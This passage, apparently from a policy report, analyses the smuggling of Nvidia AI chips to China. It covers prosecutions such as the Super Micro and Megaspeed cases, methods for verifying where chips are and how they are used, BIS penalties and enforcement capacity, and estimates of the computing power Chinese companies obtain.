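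On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian whose company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. That would be more serious than selling to a private cloud company, but so far it is an accusation.

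In another Los Angeles case, a Chinese citizen living in southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to a conspiracy involving chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

Prosecutors can also bring a conspiracy case when no chips have moved. They charged three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, with trying to buy hundreds of servers through companies in Thailand. The Department of Justice says that English signed a certificate naming a Thai company as the end user, and that the three discussed "fake" corporate niceties in their messages. Prosecutors describe two orders, from October 2023 and April 2024, neither of which went through.

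Other governments have also begun to prosecute. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a more powerful chip than the B200, had entered China.

The sums in these cases measure different things:

| Case | Figure | What it measures | Admitted or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, all orders | $2.5 billion | Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 | Alleged; Sun has admitted conspiracy |
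| Super Micro, spring 2025 | At least $510 million | Servers diverted to China in a few weeks | Alleged; Sun has admitted conspiracy |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Servers smuggled | Alleged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | Chips exported, including attempts | Admitted by Hsu and Hao Global |
| Los Angeles plea | "Tens of millions" | Chips exported | Admitted |
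| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Payments received | Alleged in the charges |
| Thai orders | No completed sale | Attempted purchases | Alleged |
| Keelung | 74 servers | Servers that entered China | Alleged |

Dennis counts roughly $974 million in four of the cases but warns that the figures are not quite comparable. The total is not a good estimate because it adds payments to the value of goods and includes accusations as if they were findings.

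### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed bought Nvidia's chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, the same month Super Micro allegedly placed its hold on the company.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the next steps in a joint statement. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

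The public learned little more until November 2026, when Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed became a political scandal. BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23. Two weeks later, prosecutors unsealed the indictment of Shao. They allege in it that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology while presenting itself as an ordinary cloud company, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). They haven't charged Megaspeed. They refer several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to be Alice Huang, but don't accuse her of wrongdoing.

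Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". It has also said it is conducting an internal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

Nvidia's statement is consistent with its decision to stop selling, because a seller can reasonably drop a customer over warning signs without having evidence that would convince a jury. Nvidia also can't see most of what happens to its chips after a server maker such as Super Micro has sold them, so readers can infer little about where the chips went from the lack of evidence in its own files.

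### Did Nvidia influence the investigation?

In August 2025, two months after the inspection, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents on the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

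The contact looked worse once Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, became public, because it gave him a possible personal interest in the case. US officials also suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement on November 16, 2026, to correct what they called inaccurate reporting on the Megaspeed investigation. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, compares the statement with the press reports and interprets it as denying that the investigation ever stopped. On this reading, the Justice Department took over in the normal way after an inspection.

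These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Commerce could have paused its part of the work while the Justice Department carried on. In their statement, the departments didn't deny that Nvidia's lawyer had written to the agents, and the Times didn't suggest that anyone had dropped the case. The accounts still differ on why the case moved. The departments didn't give a date for the transfer, which would help settle the question because emails sent in August can't have caused a transfer in June or July.

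House Democrats opened an inquiry on November 19 into whether Commerce had let Nvidia interfere in the US investigation of Megaspeed. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and enforces the rules aggressively, including against chip smuggling. Nvidia replied that, as an American company, it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance.

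Nvidia's answer is partly reasonable, since Commerce had asked for its records and companies routinely talk to the agencies that question them. But the lawyer had no obvious need to mention the head of BIS when writing to BIS agents, who could easily have taken it as pressure even if he only meant to explain why he was writing. Kessler's reported reply was the right one. Based on what is public so far, Nvidia tried to get closer to the investigation than it should have. Nobody has shown that this weakened the case, and the transfer gave it to people who can bring criminal charges.

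Critics, not all of them Democrats, also say Commerce acts too slowly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until about two years after the investigation began.

Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive. An earlier listing would have warned every other supplier, but it would have done less to stop people who were already hiding Megaspeed's name behind other companies, as Liaw and Shao allegedly were.

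### What the cases leave out

Admissions by Sun, Hsu and the Los Angeles defendant show that chips have been diverted, sometimes on a large scale. They don't show how common diversion is, because American prosecutors see some kinds of smuggling far more often than others. Prosecutors need witnesses, records and defendants they can arrest, and these are easier to find when part of the scheme took place in the United States. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer was American, the payments passed through New York banks, and Liaw and Sun were in California.

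Suppose two smuggling routes each carry 10,000 chips a year. The first starts with a shell company in Texas, and American agents detect 20% of the chips. The second starts with a foreign dealer and never touches the United States, and the agents detect 2%. They would know about 2,000 chips from the first route and 200 from the second. Anyone relying on their press releases would think that about 91% of smuggled chips passed through the United States, when the true share is 50%.

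Careless smugglers are probably overrepresented in these cases too. Several defendants discussed their plans in text messages, and Sun prepared the replicas in front of a camera. Smugglers who write nothing down and use real companies with offices are harder to find and much harder to convict.

The number of cases also depends on how hard the government looks for smuggling. By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, and Shao is the 18th. The increase may mean that more people are smuggling chips, that agents are catching more of them, or both. Estimating total smuggling requires other evidence, such as sales records.

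Prosecutions also lag well behind the conduct. The Super Micro charges came in 2026 for orders that began in 2024, and Liaw's case will continue into 2027. None of these cases can show whether the November 2026 rules work, and many cases testing those rules may not reach court before 2028 or later.

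## Finding diverted chips and penalizing those responsible

To stop a diversion while it is under way, instead of waiting years for a prosecution, BIS has to find out where the chips are now, and preferably who is using them. Its possible sources of information cover different parts of a chip's life:

| Source | What BIS can learn | What BIS can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export filings and licenses | What left the United States, and the declared buyer | Later sales between foreign companies |
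| Reports from sellers and data centers | Customers, quantities and inventories | Anything the company hides or doesn't know |
| Trackers hidden in shipments | The route of a suspicious shipment | Shipments that nobody suspected |
| Visits | Whether the chips are in the building that day | Later moves, and sites nobody declared |
| Tips | The real buyer, and who knew | Schemes in which every insider keeps quiet |
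| Timed replies from the chip | Roughly where a running chip is | Chips in transit or switched off, and who uses them |

### Records, trackers and tips

An American exporter files the details of a server shipment electronically before it leaves the country, and BIS can see the filing. The US government often has no record of where the servers go next. If a Singapore dealer resells them to a data center in Malaysia, the government learns of the sale only if the dealer applies for a license, as the November 2026 rule now generally requires.

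Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a few large distributors that sell Nvidia's chips to many small resellers around the world. BIS or an outside auditor could pick chips at random and trace them through invoices, freight documents and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge documents.

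Investigators can also track shipments. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Trackers work in transit, when the chips are switched off and can't be checked electronically.

Insiders can tell BIS things that no inspection would show. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create incentives for people to report illegal exports to BIS, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission runs the best-known American program of this kind, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects in larger cases. A similar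 reward could persuade a broker or warehouse manager to report a diversion. But a share of the fine is worth little if the offender is a shell company with no assets, unless the program pays from a common fund.

### Visiting the data center

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which an officer visits a foreign buyer before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company.

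The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case show how a buyer might fool an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of whoever shows them around, make sure the machines work, and check the serial-number stickers for tampering. Attestation is a stronger test. A running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which a replica lacks even if it has the right sticker.

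Inspectors can catch most buyers who divert a large share of their chips by checking a random sample, but they will usually miss small diversions. If a buyer has secretly sold a tenth of its chips and the inspector asks to see 20 at random, there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one is missing (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the buyer has sold only one percent, the chance falls to 18 percent.

BIS could also name a few serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald discuss. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one fleet of 1,056. But BIS would first have to build a register of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

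Live video costs less than a visit, but the company being checked controls what the camera shows, and AI can now generate fake footage in real time. An auditor can make faking harder by asking for things the company could not have prepared for, such as the opening of a particular rack.

All these methods check only what a buyer has declared. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program. An inspector who finds every declared chip in place in Johor likewise learns nothing about an undeclared warehouse.

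### Timing a reply from the chip

Location verification by response time relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. In optical fiber they cover about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. A check works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but can't produce it.
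2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. Nobody could have recorded the answer in advance, because the number is new.
5. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

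If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen, though the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. A reply in 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometers of the server.

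The calculation gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server. A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but busy networks and indirect routes can delay replies from nearby chips too. A 30-millisecond reply from a chip in Johor, for example, would not rule out Shenzhen. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links and newer cables that carry signals at close to 300,000 kilometers per second, which extends the 10-millisecond limit to 1,500 kilometers.

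*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Washington policy institute IAPS, found that locating chips by their response times is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Whether it is precise enough depends on where the chip is, though. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip that answers a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in either country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests checking such measurements against network maps from internet providers.

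### Cost and limits

Researchers have demonstrated a simple version on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. The highest annual figure is only about the price of 400 H200s, though the estimates exclude the cost of inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious about timed replies. It calls their cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It still recommends them, backed by physical inspections, over the alternatives.

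The check works only when a chip is installed, running and connected, so it can't detect a diversion in transit until the chip fails to appear. Someone could also distort the measured time by interfering with the network or a landmark server. A smuggler's simplest response is to keep the chip from answering. A missing answer helps a regulator only if somebody knows that the chip should have answered, and from where. CSET therefore wants one body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent company certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

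### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool data center operators use to monitor their chips and confirm the chips' identity. It estimates the chips' location using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it is free and open source. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped get sales approved.

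Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing to supply a company that won't install the tool. But the requirement doesn't cover a front company that poses as a bank or a university. Nvidia also profits from the sales it would be checking. Its chief executive told senators on December 3 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### The Chip Security Act

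Congress may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate version would give exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it away from its licensed location. A later phase would add stronger protections.

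The bill does not specify how to verify a chip's location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved in March 2026 calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, would have accepted timed replies, regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. This flexibility makes compliance cheaper, but it also makes the law's value depend heavily on which methods the Commerce Department accepts, since a certificate provides much less information than a signed reply from the chip.

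On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. It contains the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of December 9, both chambers still had to vote on it.

The chip industry has fought the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Although Foster has nothing in writing, Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports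 his account and makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible.

The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that American chips power. Any software that communicates with outside servers gives attackers another target. The risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, but one that let an official switch off the chip remotely would be dangerous. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds that timing a chip's replies protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the method, which reveals which chip answered and how far away it might be, but nothing about the customer's data. However, foreign buyers may not believe that the chip does only this,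 as China's suspicions about the H20 showed.

Tech Policy Press points out that a location check also can't show who is using a chip. For rented computing power, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much capacity a cloud company has assigned to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

### What BIS can inspect

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, covering everything BIS controls, not only chips. The 11 export control officers BIS had stationed abroad did most of the checks.

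The auditors examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. Eight specialists chose the targets, largely by searching millions of shipping records by hand. One specialist looked at transactions from 12 months back, while another looked at some up to five years old. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's main system.

BIS replied that almost 20 percent of these checks (132 of 676) had ended without a favorable rating, which it took as evidence that they work. But in 94 of those 132 cases, the officer couldn't complete the check. Officers found signs of a violation in only 38, less than 6 percent of all checks. BIS may choose its targets for chip checks more carefully, but the audit suggests it needs better records and software as well as more inspectors.

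BIS's enforcement budget is $122 million, according to Torres Trade Law. That is less than a quarter of the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in a few weeks of 2025. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $301 million and 370 more positions for enforcement, out of $450 million for the whole agency. The request includes 40 more officers abroad, Mondaq reports. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that enforcement resources should be "orders of magnitude larger", according to Ford (2026), but even the full request would not triple the enforcement budget. BIS also has to plan for any growth, and GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016.

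### How large a penalty can be

BIS can impose civil penalties itself. The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum at about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is usually the greater amount. If the Tokyo dealer had illegally shipped the 2,048 H200s in the Manila order, at about $30,000 each, the chips would have been worth $61 million and the maximum penalty would have been about $123 million.

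Only a court can impose criminal penalties, which for willful violations go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

BIS rarely has to go to the civil maximum. Under guidelines that it revised in September 2024, the starting point depends on how serious the violation was and whether the company reported it:

| Violation | Company reported it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
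| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction's value | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

For a $10 million sale, the starting penalty is at most $5 million for an ordinary violation that the company reported and at most $20 million for an egregious one that it did not report. BIS then adjusts the amount for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program.

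Applied Materials, a California company that makes chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay the maximum penalty, about $252 million. It had shipped about $126 million worth of equipment to South Korea for assembly and then, without a license, to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List.

Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing chips, faced both civil and criminal penalties in July 2025. It agreed to plead guilty over sales of about $45 million to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Some employees had disguised the university under another name. Cadence received some credit for cooperating but none for disclosure, because it hadn't reported the sales itself. BIS set a civil penalty of $95 million. After the agencies credited overlapping payments, Cadence owed a total of a little over $140 million, about three times the value of those sales.

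Neither case involved AI chips, but BIS would calculate a penalty in a chip case the same way. Fines on this scale can deter a large company with a business to protect, but they have little effect on a shell company that can't pay.

### Self-disclosure and denial orders

Voluntary self-disclosure halves the starting point for a penalty. If only the fine mattered, a company would gain by reporting itself only if it thought BIS had at least an even chance of finding out otherwise. With so few inspections, many companies could reasonably decide not to report. The risk of criminal charges changes that calculation, and so would a reward for employees who report their employer.

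In 2023, BIS began treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor when setting penalties. Its enforcement chief at the time credited the change with a rise of nearly 80 percent that year in disclosures of potentially serious violations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also stopped letting companies settle without admitting what they had done.

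A denial order may be BIS's strongest tool against foreign companies. It bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it. A data center in Kuala Lumpur might ignore an American fine, but it can't easily replace Nvidia's chips, software and repairs. If a violation seems imminent, BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days, and renew it, without first hearing from the company. After a criminal conviction, it can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

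### Can companies do the checking?

Critics can object that targeted rules require more inspection than BIS can supply. For instance, a data center's compliance with the remote-access rule can change with each new customer. In the audited period, BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled good. Bureaucracy Times says BIS did not specify how it will measure whether the November rule works.

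Defenders of the rules answer that companies can do most of this work. Data center operators and server makers know their customers, and Nvidia can require location software. Avellar and Grunewald think that, given BIS's resources, the most practical methods are those that rely on private companies, and they suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors. BIS already uses private laboratories to test chips bound for China.

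This would help BIS gather information but not act on it. Suppose a million chips are set to report their location every month, and one in a thousand fails to do so for an innocent reason, such as a repair. BIS would receive 12,000 false alarms a year, eight times the number of checks it was making. A former BIS agent quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) expects many false positives and would rather spend the money on inspections and paperwork that traces chips through the supply chain. Many alarms would come from the same buildings, and operators could explain most of them by email, but BIS staff would still have to decide which explanations to doubt.

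Companies that want to comply will send the most accurate reports, while smugglers will send whatever looks normal. Honest companies also need BIS to answer their questions about unclear rules, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it puts more emphasis on enforcement.

More officers would make the companies' information much more useful. If the 11 officers abroad did nearly all the checks in 2022 and 2023, each handled about 130 a year. At that rate, 40 more officers could make about 5,000 additional checks a year. That would be enough to visit many data centers whose reports are inconsistent, though far too few to monitor every data center that rents out AI chips.

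## How much computing power restricted companies still obtain

Chinese companies get advanced computing power by buying American chips legally, buying smuggled ones, renting chips in other countries, or using chips designed in China. Prosecutors and inspectors see only part of the smuggling, so any total is an estimate.

Analysts usually convert chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 in dense 8-bit arithmetic. An H200 also counts as one because it has the same total processing performance (TPP), while a B200 counts as about 2.3 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit understates the usefulness of the H20, whose fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

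The fullest public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which dates from spring 2026 and mostly covers chips acquired by the end of 2025:

| Channel | H100e | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales data and company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation from known cases |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and production data |
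| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The total of 2.8 million H100e is about 14 percent of the 20 million that leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen the first estimate, also arrived at 2.8 million by working backward from the computing power that Chinese companies need for their models. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

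### Legal purchases and Chinese chips

Nearly half of the legal total comes from H20s. Most of the rest comes from chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2023.

Licensed H200s have added little to the computing power of restricted companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by early November 2026. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it delivered 80,000 or more, but that figure probably includes chips that Beijing kept off the mainland.

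If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 880,000 chips that BIS approved, ChinaTalk's total would have been nearly a third higher. These chips are old but still useful. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* predicted in December 2025 that developers would keep training top models with H200s throughout 2026.

Huawei makes more than three quarters of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's count. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated about 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, even though it assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than public estimates suggest.

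*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) forecasts that the Chinese share will keep growing. Because few foreign chips are allowed into China, Huawei can lead the market there and still fall well short of what its customers want.

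### Smuggled chips

The most careful estimate of smuggling, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false reports and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

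The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by how much each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, for a total of 700,000.

The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators are assumed to have detected. Before any other adjustment, the total would be about 350,000 H100e if the known 282,000 were 80 percent of it, but 2.8 million if they were 10 percent. The known figure also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine tenths of it. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and without Megaspeed the known figure falls to about 171,000 H100e. On the other hand, Grunewald cites a report that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments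 of about 240,000 banned chips to China, some of which may overlap with the known cases.

Earlier estimates were lower, though their ranges overlap:

| Estimate | Year covered | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

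The first row is Epoch AI's conversion of an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS 2025). Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts for more than twice as much as an H100. New cases also change the estimates quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when its analyst added the Super Micro indictment.

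### The 1.5-gigawatt figure

In November 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Many news outlets repeated the figure, which excludes the H20 and similar chips. It comes from a model SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, which tracks each chip from factory to destination.

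The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts could power depends on the type of chip. An eight-chip H200 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the total would be 1.2 million H200s. A B200 server draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so the total would be 840,000 B200s, equivalent in computing power to 1.9 million H100s. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, both totals fall by about a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a total of "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes only one kilowatt per chip.

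Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis published some supporting evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Legal trade can explain part of this gap, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went next. A server shipped legally through Malaysia therefore counts as a Taiwanese import in China's statistics but not as an export to China in Taiwan's.

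The prices are more suspicious, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. They call the public data "infallible", which is too strong, since customs records don't show which chips are inside a server. But the total leaves out chips smuggled from the United States, which they believe are the largest source.

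In September 2026, Juniewicz made a narrower comparison for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total for smuggling.

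The SemiAnalysis figure covers almost a year more than Epoch AI's, which may help explain why it is much higher. At the same prices, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e in 2026. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives nearly 1.3 million, well within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. This makes the SemiAnalysis figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because some of the $11 billion probably went on lawful servers.

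### Rented chips

The largest channel in ChinaTalk's estimate is also the least certain. The analyst added up the known data centers that serve Chinese companies, mainly a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, and then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. He asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power goes to Chinese customers, but none would tell him.

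*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e for American cloud computing alone. The upper end would be more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all four channels. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still trying to map these rentals in August 2026.

In one of the publicly known deals, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, or 45 times the threshold in the remote-access rule.

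Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity abroad just before the rule came out. Cloud companies have since delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of business, according to a SemiAnalysis count in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price Tencent paid, that would have covered roughly 360,000 H100e, about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips. This comparison only indicates the scale, because contracts differ in length.

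### Is the total now 2.8 million or 4.6 million?

In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the remote-access rule and is now probably too high.

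Growth could explain most of the difference from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing in the country at the end of June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier. (An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second.) Chinese statistics of this kind normally use 16-bit arithmetic, in which case the total would be about 2.2 million H100e. A government speech gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e, which is reasonably close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

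The official figures don't show who owns the chips or how they got there, but they show enough growth that a count from spring 2026 is already well out of date.

### Shortages and the lag in models

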